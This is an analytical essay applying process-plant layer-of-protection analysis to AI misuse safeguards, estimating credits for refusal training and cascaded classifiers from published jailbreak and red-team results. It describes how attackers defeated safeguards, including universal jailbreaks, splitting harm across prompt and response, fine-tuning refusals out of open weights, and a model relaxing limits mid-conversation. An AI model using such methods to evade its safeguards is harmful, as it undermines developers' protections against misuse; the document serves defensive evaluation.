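Littlewood and Strigini think probability can be applied to deliberate attacks. In their view, "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not whether anyone can predict when failures will occur. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input, but its owner doesn't know about the bug or when that input will arrive. Likewise, an attacker acts deliberately, but the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. Probability can describe that uncertainty, even if the number expresses a degree of belief and doesn't come from repeated experiments.

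Littlewood and Strigini concede that the estimates can be poor. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on a one-off attack by a hostile government. AI misuse has a similar range, from the many people who try to jailbreak models for fun to the very few who might want to build a biological weapon. Those few matter most in the scenarios that worry developers. Still, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a claim such as "design A is better than design B" can hold over a wide range of inputs, and that writing down the probabilities lets other people challenge them.

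Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, dispute a defence of the usual formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. They object that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what the defender knows and may include the defender's analysis. If attackers avoid the attacks that experts rank as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong.

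One of their invented examples is uncomfortably close to how a developer might read its own data. Type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so the defender decides to strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers include an elite group and an ordinary group.

| | Type A succeeds | Type B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
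| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 | 110 of 1,011 |

Type B works better for both groups of attackers. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. Similarly, a safeguard's failure rate in ordinary traffic, where most attempts come from amateurs, may be a poor guide to how often it would fail against an expert.

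Their other main example concerns what attackers can find out beforehand. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so a standard analysis predicts plan B and recommends spending the whole defence budget against it. But if the attackers can check in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A whenever it won't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The gain is small, but the recommendation changes. A developer could likewise spread its effort over several kinds of misuse.

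Brown and Cox make a strong case against treating the choice of attack as a random event. They offer less argument against measuring how well a safeguard resists a given attack by a given kind of attacker, and they accept models that explicitly represent the attacker's decisions.

Littlewood and Strigini's own mathematics shows how such measurements could take the attacker's choice into account. They consider two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in. If A and B miss a fraction Q_A and Q_B of attacks on average, then

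P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same attacks are hard for both detectors, and negative when the detectors have different weaknesses. Suppose two types of attack are equally common and each detector misses 2% of one type and 38% of the other, or 20% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 0.04.

| Weaknesses of the two detectors | Both miss type 1 | Both miss type 2 | Average |
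|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak on type 2 | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.072 |
| Each weak on a different type | 0.0076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |

With the first pair, an attacker who knows the weakness will use only type 2 and get past both detectors 14% of the time, several times more often than the multiplication suggests. With the second pair, the choice of type makes no difference. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want defenders to test detectors by category of attack and not just on an average mixture, because attackers control the mixture. A relief valve can have one PFD for a scenario because nobody chooses the demands on it.

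### How process plants have adapted LOPA to attacks

Two adaptations from industrial cybersecurity take opposite approaches. In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) keep the multiplication and add attacks to the calculation. They point out that a plant's control and safety systems may have separate sensors, valves and power supplies but still exchange data over a network. An attacker who takes over the control system can use that link to reach the safety system, so the two are no longer independent.

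They worked through the example of a chemical reactor that might overflow, simulated on an industrial control testbed at Qatar University. Ordinary LOPA required the safety system to have a credit of at least 113. When they included attacks but assumed the safety system was perfectly secure, the requirement rose to 117. It rose to 500 when they assumed that a direct attack on the safety system would succeed with probability 0.003, and that an attacker who had already taken over the control system would get across its link to the safety system with probability 0.0426.

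Their equation also implies that if the probability of a successful direct attack is above about 0.0067, no safety system can meet the target, however reliable its hardware. Better valves don't help if an attacker switches off the whole safety function. The AI counterpart would be a universal jailbreak, which makes the safeguards' performance on ordinary harmful requests almost irrelevant.

The algebra is sound, but the inputs are weak. Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities on their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and they present the case as an illustration. They admit that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. Near the limit, changing the probability of a direct attack by 0.001 changes the required credit by about 80%. Nobody knows an AI safeguard's failure rate against skilled attackers nearly that precisely.

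*Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, by Kenexis president Marszal, presents a way to assess attacks without estimating their probability. The team takes each scenario in an existing hazard study and asks whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could cause it and disable every safeguard. If there is at least one safeguard the attacker could not disable, the team goes to the next scenario. Otherwise, the severity of the harm determines a security level from 1 to 4, which is a set of requirements for protecting the computers, not a failure probability.

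In Marszal's example, a reactor overheats when a computer-controlled valve cuts off the cooling gas. Two alarms and an automatic trip protect it, and an intruder could disable all of them. If the accident could kill one person, the plant needs level 2, which it can manage. If the accident could release a toxic cloud that kills many people off site, the plant needs level 4, which would be very difficult and expensive. Marszal recommends adding a second trip made from a temperature sensor and a simple analogue relay, which has no software to hack.

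This test transfers well to AI, where an analyst could ask whether a safeguard stack contains anything that a user cannot defeat by choosing the right words. Refusal training and classifiers respond to text that the attacker writes, while an identity check or a shortage of materials does not. Marszal's rule is too generous in one respect, though, because a safeguard that nobody can hack may still fail for ordinary reasons. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 is less reassuring if an intruder can overpressure the vessel repeatedly.

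The nuclear industry has had the same argument for decades. US regulators left sabotage out of their safety goals because they saw no basis for measuring the risk. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, still call estimates of attack likelihood "controversial at best". They want plants to show that an attack would be difficult rather than unlikely. They therefore favour methods that use a scenario's difficulty in place of its frequency. They also warn that a single cause can sometimes produce every failure needed for an accident, and a capable attacker may be such a cause.

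### Which parts of the method transfer

Khlaaf warns that borrowed terms such as "red teaming" suggest a rigour that AI developers may not have achieved, and can give a false sense of safety. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers were using the term for searching a model for harmful outputs, which she would call boundary or stress testing. Some recent exercises, including the long attack on the Constitutional Classifiers++ systems, are closer to the original meaning because they target the safeguards. The term "layer of protection" carries the same risk, since a reader who knows LOPA will assume that somebody has checked that the layer is independent.

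Khlaaf accepts some borrowing. She recommends methods that look at the whole system, and wants developers to assess a model for a defined use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general. LOPA's requirement that a layer be specific to one scenario has much the same effect, since a classifier trained to spot questions about nerve agents would not count as a layer in a scenario about hacking a power grid.

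The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) raises the question of whether the popular image of AI guardrails is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks. Safety engineers in many industries use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it, and physical barriers above rules. By that principle, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would rank above a classifier, and a classifier above a usage policy. Using one model to guard another carries a risk of common cause failure, because text that fools one may well fool the other if both came from the same base model.

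The independence criterion needs some rewording for an attacker. The analyst looks for a discovery that would get someone past two layers, rather than a broken part that would disable both. Auditability needs no rewording, and access security and management of change, from CCPS's longer list, seem if anything more important against an attacker. An analyst can apply all of these criteria without knowing how many attackers there are.

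Dependability is harder, because it requires a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A claim that a classifier fails one time in a hundred means little unless the developer specifies who is attacking, how many attempts they get and whether they already know a method that works. With those conditions specified, a developer can test the claim and compare two designs. A developer can validly multiply the PFDs of several layers only if they all assume the same attacker and each PFD after the first is measured on attempts that got past all earlier layers.

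## What credit does refusal training deserve?

Unlike the other safeguards around a hosted model, refusal training is built into the model itself by the developer. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers measures both inside the model and in the system around it, and describes the whole field as nascent. The location matters a great deal in LOPA because a safeguard inside the model shares nearly everything with the source of the danger.

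### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This encodes a good deal of knowledge about biology and programming in the model, some of which could help an attacker. Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant by giving it requests, scoring its responses, and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. In refusal training, the requests are harmful, and responses score well if they decline or give only the safe part of an answer.

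OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes where the training examples come from. For biology, OpenAI used real conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two, based on threat scenarios covering a broad range of dangerous agents. For cybersecurity, it built simulated environments in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. It also used adversarial training, in which an attacking model writes prompts meant to get past the refusals and the main model learns to resist them.

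Refusal training changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Developers rely on this when they measure dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company has "helpful-only" versions of its models without any safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on a similar unreleased variant of Astra, OpenAI's next model, made from the same checkpoint (saved copy) as the variants with safeguards.

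### Is it specific to the scenario?

Refusal training is specific only where the developer has trained for the scenario. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tries to jailbreak models before and after release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the institute needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get past the same model's safeguards against other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to the developer's investment in preventing biological misuse. These times cover all of the model's safeguards, so refusal training may account for only part of the gap.

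Davies found little sign that a sufficiently capable model will recognise harmful requests in areas nobody trained it on. In a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. An analyst therefore can't apply a good refusal score in biology to a scenario about power grids.

In some scenarios, refusals can also work exactly as designed and still not prevent the harm. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. Refusal training deserves no credit for that scenario, just as a relief valve sized for a blocked outlet gets no credit for a runaway reaction.

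### The comparison with a plant's control system

In a chemical plant, the closest equivalent to refusal training is the ordinary control system. It both runs the process and keeps it within safe limits, much as one network both answers requests and refuses some of them. LOPA credits the control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10, and only if the system had no part in starting the accident.

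In a misuse scenario, a person initiates the harm, so by this analogy refusal training could earn a credit of up to 10. But OpenAI also plans for the possibility that Astra takes harmful actions in cybersecurity that no user requested. In that case, any tendency to take the action and any tendency to hold back would come from the same network, so an analyst would give refusal training no credit.

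The analogy is too generous to refusal training in some ways. A control loop's credit of 10 is based on long experience with sensors and valves, whereas the failure rate of refusal training depends on how cleverly a request is worded. Engineers can also separate two control loops in a plant, but a language model's knowledge of virology and its tendency not to share it are spread through the same weights, and anyone who obtains the weights obtains both.

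The analogy is too harsh in one respect, because a developer can send a model thousands of test requests in an afternoon, while a depot's alarm may face a real demand only a few times in its life. If the cap of 10 exists because nobody can demonstrate anything better, a developer with enough good test data might reasonably claim more credit. Whether the available data are good enough depends on what the tests measure.

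### What the published scores measure

The figures below are for models without their production classifiers, so they come close to isolating the effect of refusal training. A score of 1 would mean every response was safe. The cybersecurity figures come from an OpenAI announcement published two days before Astra's system card.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Unsafe responses, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
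| Severe biology requests | 0.943 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.998 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 1 in 500 |
| Dual-use biology requests | 0.911 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.970 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 1 in 33 |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 0.59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.915 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 1 in 12 |
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 0.969 (Claude Fable 5) | 0.947 (Claude Fable 5.1) | about 1 in 19 |
| The same requests on claude.ai | 0.995 (Claude Fable 5) | 0.995 (Claude Fable 5.1) | about 1 in 200 |

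Each result in the last column depends on who wrote the requests, so it shouldn't be read as a PFD or used to give refusal training a credit of 500 for severe biology. The biology tests use synthetic prompts kept out of training, prompts from red teaming and prompts from real traffic. Anthropic's test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and its grading is deliberately strict, so many of the responses it counted as failures actively discouraged the user. The rows therefore can't be used to rank the two companies.

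An outside test of Astra gave a much lower number. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, even in a configuration with additional safeguards. SecureBio had noted that the previous model's unrefused answers varied in how risky they were, so the other 17.1% were not all dangerous. Still, 1 in 6 and 1 in 500 are very different starting points for a calculation, and the difference comes largely from which requests each tester chose and how they graded the answers.

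Another problem is that the rise from 59% to 91.5% in the cybersecurity row may be partly due to how the test prompts were selected. OpenAI's static jailbreak tests, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, use fixed prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are therefore expected. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, but have unrelated weaknesses. If a tester collects only attacks that beat the first model, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

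OpenAI better addressed another concern, that a model might learn to recognise the style of the attacker it trained against. Half of the static prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. Astra still refused at high rates, which suggests that it learned more than the training attacker's style.

Training a model to refuse more can also make it wrongly refuse benign requests, which engineers would call spurious trips. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the share of benign biology requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The trade looks like a good one in this case, because unsafe responses to severe requests fell by a factor of almost 30.

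### Why an average is not a PFD

Even a perfectly representative refusal rate would measure only single requests, but people can retry. If attempts are independent, someone using cybersecurity jailbreaks that work on Astra 8.5% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. A fixed list of prompts also can't capture how attackers adjust after a refusal.

OpenAI's multiturn test comes closer to what LOPA needs. An automated attacker talks to the model, reads its replies and changes its approach. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe assistance in any of them. If D(n) is the share of cases in which the model passes, then

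PFD against n attempts = 1 − D(n)

credit against n attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − D(n))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 95% of the time when the attacker has one attempt and 60% when the attacker has 50. Its credit falls from 20 to 2.5. An analyst could choose the number of attempts that matches the attacker in the scenario, which is much better than applying one average to every attacker. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. The result still depends on how good the automated attacker is, and a skilled person might do better with the same budget.

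Anthropic's results also suggest that single requests are easier to handle safely than longer conversations. In child safety tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim. The two tests use different grading rules, so length does not explain the whole gap. But Anthropic's reviewers, who looked at several kinds of harm, also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

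Human experts have done better still. By December 2025, Davies's team had jailbroken every model it had tried, including those with classifiers as well as refusal training, though the time required had risen a lot. Jailbreaking one model took ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Models have become more robust since then, but OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat has a PFD close to 1 against an attacker with the necessary skill and a free week.

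### The same safeguard in different versions

A PFD is also specific to a particular configuration. The last two rows of the table show the same Claude model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Adding Anthropic's prompt reduced harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5%, a factor of 11. Businesses that build on the bare model write their own instructions, so they can't assume that the 0.5% figure applies to their products.

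New versions of a model can also be worse at refusing harmful requests than old ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than Fable 5 when neither had a system prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 on severe biology requests, down from 0.958 for GPT-5.5, before Astra raised the score to 0.998. Neither company appears to have set out to weaken refusals. Developers retrain a model for many purposes at once, and refusals can change as a side effect.

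SecureBio found a more serious case in October 2026. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its classifiers off, rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every request in the benchmark. OpenAI released the model on November 17, after the fix.

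Variants with full production safeguards refused these requests throughout. That is good news about the safeguard stack, but anyone who tested only the complete product would have missed the problem, just as a closed isolation valve beside a relief valve can go unnoticed.

A developer can turn off the other safeguards and test the model alone. Refusal training can therefore be auditable, as long as someone repeats the test for every release. Anthropic published its figures for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement ten weeks later. An analyst who kept using the September figures would be assessing a model that had been replaced.

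### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that people can run the models on their own computers. The developer then has no control over classifiers or accounts, and refusal training is often the main safeguard left. It is poorly suited to the job because someone who has the weights can continue training the model until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing power than making the model.

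Davies reported much less progress on safeguards for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because attackers can manipulate the weights directly and remove any guardrails. According to a summary of his talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise. More importantly, once somebody shares a copy without refusals, later users need no skill to get around them, and the developer can't recall the copy. The refusals in the original may still stop a casual user who never looks for the altered copy, but for anyone else their PFD is 1.

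Filtering the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models altered after training by earlier methods, and the filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities.

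Despite that resistance, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems less promising for cybersecurity because much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming skill.

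In LOPA terms, filtering is more like storing less gasoline than adding an alarm, so an analyst would reassess what the model can help with and give filtering no credit as a protection layer.

### No credit, or a little?

An analyst can treat refusal training as part of the process, estimating how often the trained model gives dangerous help and starting the calculation from that rate. This prevents double counting. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests a year produce 85 harmful answers. If the analyst starts from the 85 answers and then multiplies by a refusal PFD of 0.085, the result is about 7, which is too low by a factor of 12. The fuel depot analysis contained the same mistake, because it included the operator's monitoring both in the initiating event and as a layer.

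The other way is to start from the people who seek help and give refusal training a modest credit for those it stops. OpenAI calls refusal training one layer of defence and does it separately from classifier training to make the two less likely to fail together. Giving it no credit would also ignore a difference between models, since an unskilled person who asks Astra directly for help with a biological weapon will almost certainly not get it from the model alone.

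A credit of 10 seems defensible for casual users of a hosted model in an area the developer has trained for. If one response in 500 is unsafe and attempts are independent, a person could ask about 50 times before the chance of getting any unsafe answer reached one in ten. With the jailbreaks behind the cybersecurity figure, that chance passes one in ten on the second attempt. Casual users mostly don't write jailbreaks, but they can copy them, so the credit also depends on the developer finding and fixing the public ones quickly.

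It is better to give refusal training no separate credit against skilled attackers with time to spare, or against anyone willing to use an altered copy of a downloadable model. Refusals may delay a skilled attacker by hours or days, which can help if someone is monitoring the account. But that benefit depends on the monitoring, so an analyst should credit the monitoring instead, if it qualifies.

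The hardest user to classify is the unskilled but persistent novice, whom OpenAI worries about most in biology at Astra's level of capability. It expects this novice to probe repeatedly for dual-use information and to need tailored help with many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting through. Suppose the novice needs 30 answers and, as in the dual-use test, the model answers one request in 33. The novice would have to make about 1,000 requests, nearly all of them refused, and many people would give up. A novice with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 30 requests. The analyst could give refusal training a credit of 10 or more against the first novice but almost none against the second, and so would have to estimate how many novices find a working jailbreak before giving any credit for the group.

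## What credit do input and output classifiers deserve?

A separate classifier has its own weights, so it may stop a jailbreak that works on the main model. This makes it a better candidate than refusal training for an independent layer. But developers now combine several classifiers in one system, and some newer components read the main model's activations, so an analyst first has to work out how many independent layers the system has.

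### From two filters to a cascade

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a written list of the content they should allow or block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but blocking help with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons agents. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and responses of both kinds. Engineers translate these, restyle some to look like known jailbreaks, and train a classifier on the result.

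The first system, from 2025, had two classifiers, either of which could block an exchange. The input classifier checked the prompt, and the output classifier checked the response as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. But each saw only half of the conversation, and red-teamers learned to produce prompts and responses that each looked harmless on its own.

An exchange classifier deals with this by reading each part of the response together with the prompt that led to it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers used a larger model for this than for the old output classifier, which made the system 50% more expensive to run. They recovered the cost with a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier, which decides. A flag at the first stage doesn't by itself cause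 a refusal, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The system averages the sum over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated its activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, according to the paper, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

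In the final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, but its first stage screens by topic, using a fast classifier to check whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the message goes to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to identify which threat category, if any, a response belongs to and to block high-risk responses. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's activations. When one fires, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

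### Two stages make one layer

The two stages of a cascade count as one layer, because the system blocks an exchange only if the first stage sends it to the second and the second also flags it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%, so its PFD is 0.069. An analyst who treated the stages as independent layers would multiply their miss rates, 0.02 and 0.05, and get a PFD of 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 69.

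The stages are more like the sensor and the valve in an automatic trip, where a fault in either disables the trip. OpenAI reduces the risk at the first stage by running two kinds of topical classifier and escalating anything that either flags. Recognising that a conversation is about biology is probably also easier than recognising a jailbreak, but flagging by topic sends many harmless biology conversations to the second stage.

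### Anthropic's results, 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic ran an automated test of the 2025 system with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. Without classifiers, 86% of them worked, and with classifiers, 4.4% did. The 86% had already got past the model's refusal training, so dividing 4.4 by 86 gives the classifiers' own PFD, about 0.05, for a credit of about 20. LOPA needs this kind of measurement for a second layer. However, the test prompts were fixed in advance, whereas human attackers adapt. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

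Anthropic then let the public attack this predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had drawn detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was harder on the classifiers than real use would be, because an automatic grader gave participants feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

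The January 2026 paper compares four designs, all trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
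|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model, so a developer can afford to leave it on for everyone. Attackers also found only one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, and it took 30 hours to find. The improvement in robustness over the cascade is less certain, since a second discovery would have raised the final system's vulnerability rate to 0.010, above the cascade's. The researchers had also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions along the way.

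The final system's one high-risk vulnerability seems to qualify as a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak only has to work on a majority of the questions, although no method worked on all eight.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that answered all eight questions for the cascade either. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So paid volunteers had made 569,000 queries without finding jailbreaks that a more determined group could find. The paper mentions no such discovery for the final system, but a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than the number of queries suggests.

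### Why vulnerabilities per query is not a PFD

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, counts only distinct methods that worked on at least six questions, whereas a PFD counts every failure. Someone who got full answers to five questions would not add to the count, nor would someone who used a known method a hundred more times. Treating the rate as a PFD would give the classifiers a credit of nearly 200,000, which exceeds SIL 4.

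The number of queries is also a poor stand-in for the number of demands. It includes every query from any user whose queries the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, so it probably includes many rough drafts and harmless trial questions. Suppose a red-teamer sends 10,000 queries and, with the last one, discovers a method that always works. The discovery rate is 1 in 10,000, but the PFD is 1 from then on for anyone who has the method.

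The figure measures how much work it takes to find a weakness, and hours are a more natural unit for that. The rate of one discovery in 1,736 hours can go into the earlier formula for systematic failures. If outsiders of similar skill spent 17,000 hours a year attacking the system, they would find about ten weaknesses. If each stayed open for ten days and drew five attempts a day, as in the earlier example, there would be about 500 successes a year. An estimate based on a single discovery could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

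The paper also gives a figure closer to a PFD. The researchers collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The best version of the probe, working alone, let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed, which would correspond to a credit of about 70. However, these attacks could not adapt to the probe, and the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe fired at any point, even late in the response.

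A simple pass or fail understates the classifiers' value in one respect. The methods that got past the 2025 system often made the model perform worse, leaving the attacker with help from a weaker model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% and 32% when the researchers applied two such methods. The drop varied a lot, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

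### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic used the same design, a probe followed by a separate classifier, to guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity when it released the model in June 2026. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the system flags. The classifiers therefore prevent a harm there only if Opus 4.8 doesn't give enough help to cause it.

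Anthropic published results for several kinds of attacker. Some tests used Opus 4.8 with nearly identical safeguards in place of Fable 5.

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark on writing exploits, with no attempt to evade | The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes |
| An outside tester using 30 public jailbreaks on single requests | Fable 5 never complied |
| An automated red-teamer with up to 400 turns per run | It completed 5% of tasks |
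| A public bounty, about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| The UK AI Security Institute | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |

The first row gives a PFD of 0.007, and the last suggests one near 1 for single requests from an expert with a few hours to spend. The outside tester and the institute both had the final launch version, so the gap between "never" and "within hours" comes from the attackers. The institute called its findings interim and warned against comparing the times with those for other models. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect.

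In the 407 flagged episodes, the flag came after 27 turns on average, which may sometimes be too late. A layer has to act before the harm is done, and a person who receives 26 turns of expert help may already have what they wanted. They probably won't in a long task such as building an exploit, but an analyst would have to check this for each scenario, as King did with the operator who had only minutes to respond to an alarm.

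The automated red-teamer comes closest to what LOPA requires, because it adapts, has a fixed budget and can go back a step when the classifiers block it. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards and 5% on Fable 5, so the stronger safeguards cut its success by a factor of about 11. The public bounty is harder to interpret because participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers can do both, at least in part.

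According to OpenAI, it gave its outside testers more help by letting four private red-teaming firms see which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked a request. This information lets an attacker beat several layers one at a time. None of the four firms found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and the company then added countermeasures.

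Fable 5's safeguards faced a real test three days after the model's release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It had earlier rejected a hacker's claim that he had broken the safeguards soon after launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

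Anthropic's account of the Amazon case is plausible, but the company was judging its own safeguards, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a failure. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. A developer needs some such definition of failure to calculate a PFD. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but that is the top level of the scale, so the claim does not rule out less severe ones.

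### Missed harm and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more innocent ones. Harmful requests are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many more wrong blocks than right ones. If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 wrong blocks and at most 100 right ones.

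Developers therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they can accept. For most of the comparisons in the January 2026 paper, the researchers set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The detection rate is the share of attacks each classifier catches at those thresholds.

An idealised example shows how much this matters. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful ones follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. Then

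share of harmful exchanges missed = Φ(t − 4)

where t is the threshold in standard deviations above the harmless average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 24% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 21 |
| 5% | 0.9% | 108 |

With this classifier, a developer who can accept only one false alarm in 1,000 can't earn a credit of 10 by adjusting the threshold. It needs a classifier that separates the two groups better. With a shift of five standard deviations, the same 0.1% limit allows a credit of about 36. At that limit, a jailbreak that reduces the shift from four standard deviations to two would get through 86% of the time.

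Tests of OpenAI's models show a similar tradeoff. Astra wrongly let through 17.1% of requests on SecureBio's benchmark, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.8%, but OpenAI reports that wrong refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. These results cover refusals as well as classifiers, so the threshold explains only part of the difference.

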